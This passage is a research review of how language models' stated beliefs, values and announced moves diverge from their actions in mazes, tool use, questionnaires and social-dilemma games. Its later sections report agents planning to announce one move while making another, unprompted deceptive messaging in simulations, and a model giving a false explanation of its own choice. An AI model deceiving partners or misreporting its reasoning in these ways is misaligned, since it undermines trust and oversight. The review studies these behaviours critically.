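The researchers needed to estimate what the model believed and what it wanted. To estimate its beliefs, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the model's activations where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. To estimate what it wanted, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the values that would best explain the agent's moves.

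With these estimates, they could split the agent's regret into two parts:

total regret = loss from acting against the belief + loss from uncertainty.

For example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in square A and a 20% chance that it is in square B. Moving left earns 10 points in A and nothing in B, while moving up earns nothing in A and 10 points in B. An agent that knew its square would always earn 10. Under this belief, the best move is left, which earns 8 on average, so uncertainty lowers the average by 2 points. If the agent moves up instead, it earns only 2 on average and loses another 6 points by acting against its belief. Its total regret is 8. Okcu and colleagues call the 6-point part the belief-action gap.

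They calculated both parts twice, once for a move they forced from the model before it could reason and once for the move it made after reasoning.

| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from acting against the belief | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning cut the loss from acting against the model's estimated beliefs by 43%, but the loss from uncertainty grew as those beliefs became less precise. If the estimates are right, reasoning helped this agent use what it already knew about the maze but did not make it more certain of where it was.

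The estimates have serious limits, though. In maze states that the probes had not seen in training, they identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% after it. The model may have become less certain of its position. Alternatively, the position may be harder for the probes to read at the end of a reasoning trace, because by then the model is about to write down a move. If so, the measured rise in uncertainty reflects the probes' accuracy rather than the model's certainty.

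The inferred values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some moves that seem to go against the model's beliefs may therefore reflect preferences that the estimated values missed. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so 0.467 and 0.268 are based on different sets of values.

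Okcu and colleagues describe three simpler cases that avoid these problems. In each, the agent walked into a wall even though the model correctly answered, in a separate prompt, that a wall blocked that direction. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often.

### When the model settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the choice formed. They cut off the reasoning at about 98,000 points across 1,276 decisions and forced the model to choose a move at each point. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the move it would eventually make. By the last quarter, this had risen to 0.92.

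The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace, after an average of six changes. In the 753 decisions where the model explicitly stated its choice in the trace, its preference almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Someone reading the trace would therefore see the model still weighing its options long after its preference had settled.

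False beliefs about the maze explain few of the changes in the model's preferred move as it reasons. The researchers asked the model six questions about its current state at various points in the reasoning. Across 682 changes in the preferred move, an answer switched between right and wrong only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a bad one, it answered all six questions correctly both before and after.

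Okcu and colleagues found that the written reasoning affects the move. When they placed the reasoning from one decision after the prompt for another, the model gave a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move that matched the transplanted reasoning and 0.13–0.17 to the move that matched the actual prompt. They also added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the model's preference every time if its probability for the move it would eventually make was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

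These results count against the idea that a model's words and moves come from unconnected processes. But the added sentence recommended a move, and a model may be more likely to follow a recommendation than to act on the implications of a fact such as "there is a wall on the left".

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a place in the model where they could predict fairly well how settled its decision was. Pushing the activations there toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might work better.

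These edits cannot replace the Hanabi experiment that van Duijn and colleagues proposed, because the maze task involved no partner and the edits targeted the choice of move rather than a belief.

### Knowing whether to use a tool

Most agents regularly have to decide whether to call a tool or rely on what the model already knows. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on this decision with 1,076 tasks. In one condition, the model listed the tools it would need without using them. In the other, it did the task with the tools available. The researchers compared both the list and the tool calls with a reference answer.

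The gap is the percentage of tasks in which the model listed the right tools but used the wrong ones, minus the percentage in which it listed the wrong tools but used the right ones. On the 310 tasks that required tools, the plain version of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had a gap of 43.87 − 1.29 = 42.58 points. The reasoning version's gap was 4.31 − 2.35 = 1.96 points. The plain version listed the right tools in 97% of these tasks but used them in only 55%. The reasoning version also completed 98% of the tasks, compared with 64% for the plain version.

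Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, had a gap of 44.51 points on the same tasks. On the 398 tasks that needed no tools, reasoning sometimes widened the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap grew from 8.55 points without reasoning to 33.67 with it. With reasoning, the model correctly stated that it needed no tool but called one anyway in 42% of these tasks. GPT-5.5 did this in 45%.

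An unnecessary tool call is a minor failure, however. It takes time and money, but it can also help check an answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning still completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools. Failing to call a required tool is worse, because the agent then has to guess.

The gap can also be misleading because it is a difference between two percentages. GPT-4o had a gap of zero on tasks that mixed both kinds of work, but it both listed and used the wrong tools in 89% of them. It listed the right tools but used the wrong ones in 4.89% of tasks and did the reverse in another 4.89%, so the two kinds of mismatch cancelled out.

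### What could carry over to teams

An agent working in a team could easily fail to draw the right conclusion from its own reasoning. A coding agent that reads "my partner is editing lines 40 to 60" has to conclude that it should edit somewhere else. If a model can write that an untried button has an infinite score and then name green as the highest, it might also acknowledge a partner's claim to some lines and then plan to edit them. Agent B did much the same in the GUID example.

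Agents that struggle to use condensed information when working alone may also struggle to use it in groups, and there is direct evidence for this. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* describes experiments with 13 models in which researchers altered the records of past experience given to agents. The agents' decisions consistently depended on the raw records, but the agents often ignored or misread condensed versions, both when working alone and when working in groups. An agent in a long team task could therefore have a condensed record of an early agreement in its context and still not act on it.

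The low mismatch rates in poker, such as the 0.7% rate, are much less likely to apply to promises. Haiku stated its decision and gave its action in the same response, with almost nothing in between. An agent that promises to leave a file alone may take dozens of other actions before it has a reason to open that file, and by then it may have learned something that makes breaking the promise attractive.

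The maze results don't extend to beliefs about a partner either, because a partner, unlike a wall, can change its plans or misunderstand a message. None of these tests can show whether an agent would put its own score ahead of a partner's, because its choices in the button, maze and tool tasks affected nobody else, and the other players in the poker games were opponents.

Single-agent tests can still help explain a failure in a team. Suppose an agent keeps editing lines that its partner has claimed. An evaluator could give the agent the same task alone and tell it that those lines are locked. If it edits them just as often, the problem is probably not specific to working with a partner. If it leaves them alone, the evaluator has reason to examine how the agent treats its partner's messages.

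## Questionnaires compared with choices

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report when asked, and revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices. A shopper might tell a survey that she prefers local apples, then buy cheaper imported ones every week. Her purchases are usually better evidence of her preferences, because she can tell a survey she prefers local apples without paying for them.

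Researchers have adapted the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. They ask a model for a general principle, then present a concrete case that the principle should decide. They count a conflict between the two answers as a gap between the two kinds of preference.

### A principle and a concrete case

Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions for *Alignment Revisited* about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity, cooperation and a few other topics. One asks whether employees' pay should depend on how much they contribute. They reworded each question ten times and measured the stated preference as the share of the 11 versions in which the model chose a given principle. GPT-4.1 answered yes to 10 of the 11 versions of the pay question, a share of 0.91. The revealed preference was the share of concrete cases in which the model chose the option that fitted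 the principle. The study used 124 concrete cases in all.

The simplest measure of the gap is the absolute deviation, the difference between the two shares. If GPT-4.1 followed the pay principle in 5 of 10 cases, the deviation would be 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41. The researchers also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)),

where p is the stated share and q the revealed share. It is zero when the shares are equal and grows steeply when a model often picks an option that it almost never endorsed in general terms. In the pay example it would be 0.24, using base-10 logarithms and adding 0.001 to each denominator, as the researchers did.

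| Average gap | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute deviation, all topics | 0.371 | 0.355 |
| Absolute deviation, reciprocity | 0.617 | 0.288 |
| KL divergence, all topics | 0.697 | 0.424 |
| KL divergence, reciprocity | 1.306 | 0.143 |

Gu and colleagues interpret GPT-4.1's higher KL divergence as a sign that context affects its internal reasoning more. The measure can't show this, because it uses the same answer counts as the absolute deviation. It is also very sensitive to unanimous answers. If GPT-4.1 had also answered yes to the eleventh version of the pay question, the deviation in the example would rise from 0.41 to 0.50, but the divergence would rise from 0.24 to 1.20.

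A more serious problem is that some of the concrete cases don't test the principle. In one pay case, a colleague who contributes 5% less than others insists on equal bonuses, and the model has to choose the likely reason. GPT-4.1 answered that the colleague wanted more money. When the low contributor was "you", it answered that performance is hard to measure. Neither answer is about how the company should pay people, so neither contradicts the principle, although the difference between them looks like a self-serving double standard.

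A driving case has a similar flaw. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had a car swerve into one person to save five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, although the model had agreed only to sacrificing one.

Comparing two versions of the same case avoids this difficulty. When GPT-4.1 played "Peter", it preferred the more attractive of two possible partners. The researchers then changed only the character's gender, keeping the same looks and income, and as "Kate" the model preferred the partner who earned more. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender.

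### When a model may decline to choose

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because, on average, it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions even when told to pick a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how much the measured gap depends on whether a model may answer neutrally.

The researchers tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection. They found each model's stated ranking by having it compare the values in pairs. For the revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions that supported different values. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values it supported and a loss for the values the other action supported. They converted these results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then calculated the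 rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other and around 0 if they are unrelated.

In the forced version, the model had to choose one of the two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

An invented example shows how the score can change. An AI system monitoring a clinical trial discovers a lie that is helping to save a life. It can report the lie, which supports truthfulness, or let it continue, which supports protection. The full ranking contains only truthfulness, protection and privacy.

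When asked to choose between values in general terms, the model narrowly favors truthfulness over protection and puts both above privacy. In the trial dilemma, however, it lets the lie continue, and across many dilemmas it favors protection most, then truthfulness, then privacy. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.5.

If the general questions also allow neutral answers, the model chooses "it depends" between truthfulness and protection. That comparison is then excluded, the two values tie for first place, and the correlation rises to 0.87.

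Finally, the dilemmas allow neutral answers too. The model answers "it depends" to every dilemma, including the trial one, except for one in which it keeps a patient's secret instead of telling the truth. That answer ranks privacy first and truthfulness last. Protection falls between them because it has no wins or losses.

| Where the model may be neutral | Stated ranking | Ranking from dilemmas | Correlation |
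| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | Truthfulness, protection, privacy | Protection, truthfulness, privacy | 0.50 |
| General questions | Truthfulness and protection tied, privacy | Protection, truthfulness, privacy | 0.87 |
| General questions and dilemmas | Truthfulness and protection tied, privacy | Privacy, protection, truthfulness | −0.87 |

The model's leanings are the same in all three rows. Only the available answers differ.

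Mahajan and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the general questions. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

Treating 0.7 as the true figure and 0.2 as an error would be a mistake, because allowing neutral answers to the general questions removes the comparisons on which the model has no firm view, and these may be the hard trade-offs that an evaluator most wants to know about. But a model doesn't contradict itself by answering "it depends" and later picking a side when it has to. The near-zero correlations aren't good evidence of inconsistency either, because they are calculated from the few definite answers that remain.

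The values a model expresses can also depend on the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred models' values from short decisions and from the order of arguments in longer responses. In five families of small models, the two sets of values were only weakly correlated.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in its prompt, with an instruction to follow it strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely raised the correlation and often lowered it, consistently so for the Claude models. But the instruction was hard to apply, because the model had to work out which of 16 values supported each action before it could use the ranking.

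### From answers on paper to play

A model's answer to a forced-choice question is still a statement. When a model chooses to report the lie in the clinical trial, it writes a letter, such as A or B, just as it does when asked about truthfulness in general, and it sends no report. These studies therefore compare a general statement with a more specific one. A mismatch between the two shows that context changes the model's answers. It does not show that the model would act against its principles as an agent, because an agent would have to notice the dilemma without a list of options and then carry out its choice.

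*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) has the same limitation. Twenty-four models rated their own altruism on a questionnaire and averaged 77.5% of the maximum score. They then chose the unselfish option in 65.6% of answers to either-or scenarios, such as whether to keep $100 or donate it. Andric concludes that models overestimate their own altruism, but a score of 77.5% on an agreement scale is not a prediction of choosing the unselfish option 77.5% of the time. The scenarios also asked the models to advise a friend rather than choose for themselves. In a pilot with a balanced third option, every model always chose it.

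Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make the closest comparison with actual play in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave 15 tests of preferences, most of them established in economics and psychology, to three models of about 30 billion parameters. The models also played three social dilemmas for one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed.

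Abels and colleagues fitted the same formula to the test answers and to the moves. It includes weights for inequality and the environment, but the part that bears most directly on cooperation is

(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff,

where a is the model's altruism, from 0 to 1. Suppose that contributing a token to a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner. The player loses 0.6 and the partner gains 0.8. With a = 0.5, contributing is worth 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the player should contribute. With a = 0, it is worth −0.6, so the player should keep the token.

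In the tests, all three models had an altruism of about 0.5, which means they valued the partner's payoff as much as their own, but in every game it was close to zero. The researchers also fitted terms for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random choices, which makes it less likely that they mistook blunders for selfishness.

In the final round of every game, when a player has no future rounds to plan for, all three models earned more for themselves than the formula fitted to the tests predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in the game with a shared pot, where they kept their own payoffs high and left their partners with little. Formulas fitted to one game did partly predict play in the others, so the models' play was more consistent across games than between the tests and the games.

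The models played unselfishly when told to care only about the partner's payoff, with estimated altruism averaging 0.93 in the games and 0.96 in the tests. It is therefore unlikely that the gap without instructions arose because the models couldn't turn concern for others into moves. A model given no goal may treat a game with tokens as a request to win tokens, which would fit the explanation that agents pursue a competing objective.

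*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared models' forecasts with their actions, both measured in dollars. Three older models played characters who chose how much of $10 to send to a partner. The partner received three times that amount and returned a small fixed sum. Before playing, each model forecast how much its character would send. The forecast errors mostly grew as the models predicted further ahead, up to six rounds. Because the models were playing characters, these errors show inconsistent role-play more clearly than a failure to act on the models' own preferences.

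Evidence is mixed on whether a model's preferences affect its behavior outside such games. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that seven models' preferences among outcomes were very consistent but failed to work as incentives. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted about 94% of the others. In *Value Leakage* (2026), however, models' persistence at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

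### People have a gap too

People also fail to do what they say they will, so a gap between words and actions doesn't set language models apart. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 exercise studies covering 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing it. A review by Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), *Beyond the cross‐section*, cites an estimate that 46% of people who intend to be physically active don't follow through.

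The causes may differ, though. Someone who plans to exercise may be tired or busy when the time comes. A model that answers a general question and then a dilemma doesn't get tired or busy, but its first answer may not be in its context when it responds to the dilemma. Gu and colleagues recommend a fresh session for each question because a model often favors answers consistent with earlier ones in its context.

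Human patterns can also be a misleading standard for models. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires predicted their behavior in tasks involving risk, bias, honesty and conformity. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. But a model that describes itself as outgoing can avoid risks without contradicting itself, even though outgoing people tend to take more of them.

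Jekauc and colleagues point out that researchers often compare a broad intention, such as exercising regularly, with a specific measure, such as minutes of exercise last week. This mismatch makes the link between intention and behavior look weaker than it is. They recommend that both measures refer to the same action, target, context and time. To apply this to a language model, researchers would replace "Do you value cooperation?" with "Will you contribute at least five tokens in the next round?" and then have the model play that round.

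## Games in which agents announce a move before making it

In a promise game, an agent announces its next move and then moves. The statement and the action concern the same choice, so researchers can compare them directly, which the questionnaires didn't allow. The games described here have no mechanism for enforcing an announcement, such as the contracts and mediators that other experimenters have added.

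### Dinner for five

In the Diner's Dilemma, five people eat together and split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap dish, which costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, or an expensive one, which costs $8 and gives $10 worth. A diner's payoff is the enjoyment minus a fifth of the bill.

If everyone orders the cheap dish, the bill is $10 and each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3. If everyone orders the expensive dish, the bill is $40 and each gets 10 − 8 = 2. If only one of the five diners orders the expensive dish, the bill is $16. The defector gets 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, and the others each get 5 − 3.2 = 1.8.

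A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill, but pays only $1.20 of the increase. The game is a social dilemma because switching leaves that diner $3.80 better off, whatever the others order, while costing each of them $1.20.

Now suppose all five diners announce the cheap dish. An agent has a profitable deviation if it would earn more by making a move other than the one it announced, given that everyone else does what they announced. For each diner, ordering the expensive dish is a profitable deviation, so "I'll order the cheap dish" is no more credible than the assurance in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

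### Four types of broken promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies broken promises by how they affect the agent and the group, assuming that the other players keep their word. Two of the examples below come from a fishing game in which three players each catch up to five fish. If the total catch exceeds nine, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.

| Type | Agent's payoff | Group's outcome | Example |
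| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | The others announce 8 fish in total. The agent announced 2 but catches 1, which saves the lake. |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | The agent announced the cheap dish but orders the expensive one. |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | The agent announced the expensive dish but orders the cheap one. |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | The others announce 8 fish in total. The agent announced 1 but catches 2, and the lake collapses. |

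In the win-win example, keeping the promise would have destroyed the lake, so a high rate of broken promises does not by itself show that a model is uncooperative.

### Promises the models did not make

The researchers tested nine models from six developers on six games, with three to five players in each.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment minus an equal share of the bill |
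| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0. The others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does. |
| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay home | Going out pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise. Staying home pays 0. |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0–5 fish | Players keep their catch, but all get 0 if the total exceeds three fish per player. |
| Public goods | Contribute 0–5 tokens | Players keep what they don't contribute, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pot. |
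| Weakest Link | Effort of 0–5 | Three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice the player's own effort |

On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

But the models had not made these promises. In each scenario, Shi and colleagues told a single model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players, all fictional, had announced, then asked for its move. They assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That is doubtful, because even a conscientious person might not feel bound by a promise that someone else made for them.

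The assignment also largely determines what the percentages mean. If each option is assigned equally often, a player that ignores its announcement and always picks the move with the highest payoff will break its word half of the time in a game with two options and five times out of six in a game with six. Across three games of each kind, this averages about 66.7%, which is exactly what GPT-5-mini scored at every group size. The 56.6% average is therefore lower than the rate for a player that ignores its announcements.

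Models that break promises at the same rate can also behave in opposite ways. In the Diner's Dilemma with three diners, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 both broke 50% of their promises. GPT-5-mini's broken promises were all selfish, so it must have ordered the expensive dish every time, while DeepSeek's were all altruistic, so it must have always ordered the cheap one.

The public goods game gives clearer evidence that an announcement can restrain a model. Contributing nothing always gives a player the highest payoff, and four of the models almost always contributed nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke only 42–49% of its promises, whereas a player that ignored its promises would be expected to break 83%. Qwen3-30B broke none.

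The prompt also told the models, "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." A model following this instruction had to break its promise whenever doing so paid more. The experiment therefore measures how much an announcement alone restrains a model that has been told to maximize its payout. Researchers could test how models treat promises without this instruction by removing it and running the same scenarios again.

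Shi and colleagues report that models took 72.9% of their opportunities for win-win deviations but only 38.4% of those for selfish ones, and they infer that most models are less willing to profit at others' expense. The rates in individual games give this inference less support. In the Diner's Dilemma and public goods games, where every profitable deviation is selfish, the models took about 76% and 66% of the selfish opportunities respectively, close to the win-win rate. The overall selfish rate is lower partly because it includes games in which another move paid at least as well as the selfish one.

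### What the models wrote when they broke a promise

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises. A score of 1 meant the explanation never mentioned the announcement, and a score of 5 meant it contained strategic reasoning, such as noting that the choice was private. They conclude that the models broke most promises without stating any awareness that they were doing so.

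The counts support a weaker conclusion. About 50% of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging the change. The share with no mention ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini, and was above half for only three of the nine models. The prompt also asked only for "brief reasoning", so leaving out the announcement is weak evidence that a model had overlooked it.

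An explanation that does mention the promise may be unreliable too. In one case, researchers assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement of 0 fish, and it caught 5. It explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more", which gave a motive for a choice it had not made. GPT-5.1 gave this explanation the highest score for awareness.

### Promises the agents write themselves

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents write their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds, and each round had three stages. First, each agent wrote a private plan for its move and its public announcement. Next, the agents made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. Finally, each agent chose its move after seeing all the announcements. After each round, agents rated how much they trusted one another, and the harness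 added those ratings to the next planning prompt.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded. The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in groups where all five agents used the same model. The figure in parentheses is the percentage of those broken announcements that were planned, meaning that the agent had announced a different move from the one in its private plan.

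| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol Bar | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Public goods | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Weakest Link | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama made a different move from the one it announced in 10% of cases in one game and 99% in another. About 79% of all broken announcements were planned, but GPT-5.2 planned very few of its own in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Agents in that game learn who else intends to volunteer before they make their final choice, so changing their move can be a sensible response.

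Averaged over the three models, agents broke their word least often in Weakest Link, as cheap-talk theory would predict when players' interests are so closely aligned. All the Claude agents kept their word in every round and earned 5 points each, the most a group can earn. But the GPT-5.2 agents earned only 0.62 on average. Selfishness doesn't explain this well, because the agents hurt their own earnings. Caution might explain it, since an agent that chooses 5 loses 10 points if anyone else chooses 0.

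### When honesty improves but cooperation does not

In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in each later round. The rate fell because the agents changed what they announced, not because they learned to cooperate. In the first round, they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Afterward, they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their average payoff stayed at about 2.00 throughout, which is what diners earn when they all order the expensive dish.

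The same trend can turn out differently in the public goods game. When all five agents use the same model, the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can calculate how much the agents gave on average from their payoffs.

| Model | Promises broken, first round | Promises broken, last round | Tokens contributed, first round | Tokens contributed, last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
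| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude became much more honest, but only Claude increased its contributions. In the first round, Llama broke almost as many promises as the other two models and contributed far more than either.

### Llama broke its word and cooperated

Llama's agents in the Diner's Dilemma are the clearest case of agents cooperating by breaking their promises. They broke 98.4% of their announcements, a slightly higher rate than GPT-5.2's, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99, almost the maximum of 3 for a group in which everyone cooperates, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00.

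Under the earlier study's classification, these broken promises were altruistic. An agent that ordered the cheap dish would have earned −1.8 instead of 2 if the other four had ordered the expensive one as announced. Although the agents cooperated almost perfectly for ten rounds, they gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, where 1, the lowest rating, means that a player "will definitely defect/lie".

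Shi and colleagues suggest that the deception may have been "collectively coordinated", but Llama's play in El Farol Bar makes this less likely. Its agents broke 98.6% of their announcements in that game and earned almost nothing, so they must have announced that they would go out and then stayed home. Two of the five could have gone out and earned 10 each without reducing the others' payoffs. In both games, Llama announced the bolder option and took the more cautious one, which produced the best joint outcome at dinner but a poor one at the bar.

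It is unclear why Llama did this. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, and this may have led Llama to give different answers. If so, the broken promises were partly a product of the experiment. However, Llama kept about 90% of its announcements in the Tragedy of the Commons, where the prompt asked the same questions.

### Groups that mix models

Llama tended to order the cheap dish, and it earned much less than its partners when they didn't do the same. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, while the others earned 2.62. These payoffs imply that the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive dish, and that Llama ordered the cheap one about 31% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

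Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama treating announcements as commitments and adjusting to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Their own measurements make this hard to accept. When one Llama agent played among Claude agents, its orders matched their announcements 55% of the time, while their orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. In the all-Llama groups, every agent announced the expensive dish and none acted as if it believed the announcements. The payoff gap can be explained without a theory of announcements, since anyone who orders the cheap dish among people who order the expensive one will subsidize them.

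The disadvantage was also inconsistent. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than their partners. A fixed difference in how the models interpret announcements wouldn't predict this reversal.

Groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 had almost no payoff gap, because nearly everyone ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. In some of these groups, the agents soon began to announce truthfully that they would order it, and their trust in one another rose to about 4 out of 5. The trust ratings tracked whether partners did what they had announced, even when they had announced that they would not cooperate. An evaluator who used trust ratings to measure cooperation would rank these groups far above the all-Llama groups, even though the all-Llama groups earned 50% more.

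### Does the experiment produce the plans?

The two studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* found that about half of the broken promises came with no mention of the promise. In *When Agents Lie*, most were planned, meaning that the agent announced a different move from the one in its private plan, even if it never acknowledged the conflict. The first study could not have found planning of this kind because its models were assigned their announcements.

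The prompts in *When Agents Lie* may also have encouraged planned deception. The agent had to answer separate questions about its move and its message, then give its "ACTUAL action", which it was told was private. The prompts for later stages also repeated the agent's plan. Okcu and colleagues found in their maze experiment that a model's move tends to follow whatever reasoning is in its context, so the written plan may have helped cause the broken promise. If so, the plan would still predict the action, but it would be poor evidence that the agent would have deceived anyone without being asked for a plan.

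*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) investigated this by removing the cues. The researchers placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources, pursued goals set out in a story and wrote free-form messages. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy, yet 28.65% of messages were deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned and 21.65% when they competed. The difference was larger when the researchers counted deception per opportunity instead of per message, because competitive agents withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources.

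Whether agents planned their deception depended on their goals. Rounds with unplanned deception outnumbered rounds with planned deception by 4.23 to 1 among aligned agents, while planned deception was more common by 4.01 to 1 among competitive agents. So competitive agents, at least, can plan deception without a prompt that separates plans from announcements. But such a prompt may explain why planning was so common in *When Agents Lie*, where even Claude's few broken promises at dinner were almost all planned.

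The form of deception also changed. In 61–93% of the rounds with planned deception, the agents sent no deceptive messages and carried out their plans by withholding, which can also happen when helping is free. In *When Agents Lie*, every agent had to announce a move each round, so an agent could not conceal its intentions by staying silent. This requirement may lead agents to make false promises instead. However, the simulation differed from the announcement games in its model, task, goals and messages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Running the Diner's Dilemma with and without the planning stage, and with the option of silence, would be a better test.

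*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitive game in which agents managed industry, armies and a shared biosphere, and could declare which attacks they intended to make. Here too, some agents made false declarations without having permission to lie. Explicit permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, not direct betrayal. Declarations did not suppress conflict, but they reduced the risk of extinction, so even unreliable announcements may have helped the group.

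### Keeping to limits on a shared resource

The GovSim benchmark tests whether models can manage a shared resource, such as a lake or a pasture, without exhausting it. To do this, they need to agree on a limit and then keep to it. Most models overused the resource heavily and often exhausted it in the first step. Bhandary and colleagues note that conversation between agents reduced overuse.

A survival rate doesn't show whether agents kept the limits they had discussed. Suppose five fishers share a lake that can replace 50 tons of fish a month. If they agree to take 15 tons each and all do so, they take 75 tons and the stock shrinks. If they agree on 10 tons each and one takes 30, the stock also shrinks, but only the second group has a say-do gap. The GovSim paper tentatively attributes agents' failures to poor reasoning, which is closer to the first case, because stronger models did better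 and models performed better when they had only one variable to reason about.

The Tragedy of the Commons game in *When Agents Lie* provides more direct evidence, because each agent announced a specific catch. Llama was the most reliable model. It broke 10% of its announcements and earned 2.05 fish a round, out of a possible 3 if everyone shares equally. GPT-5.2 broke 74% and Claude 54%, and each earned about 1.1. In the first round, the Claude agents broke 95% of their announcements and earned nothing. These results are consistent with agents destroying the lake by breaking their announced limits, although Claude and GPT-5.2 may also have announced worse limits.

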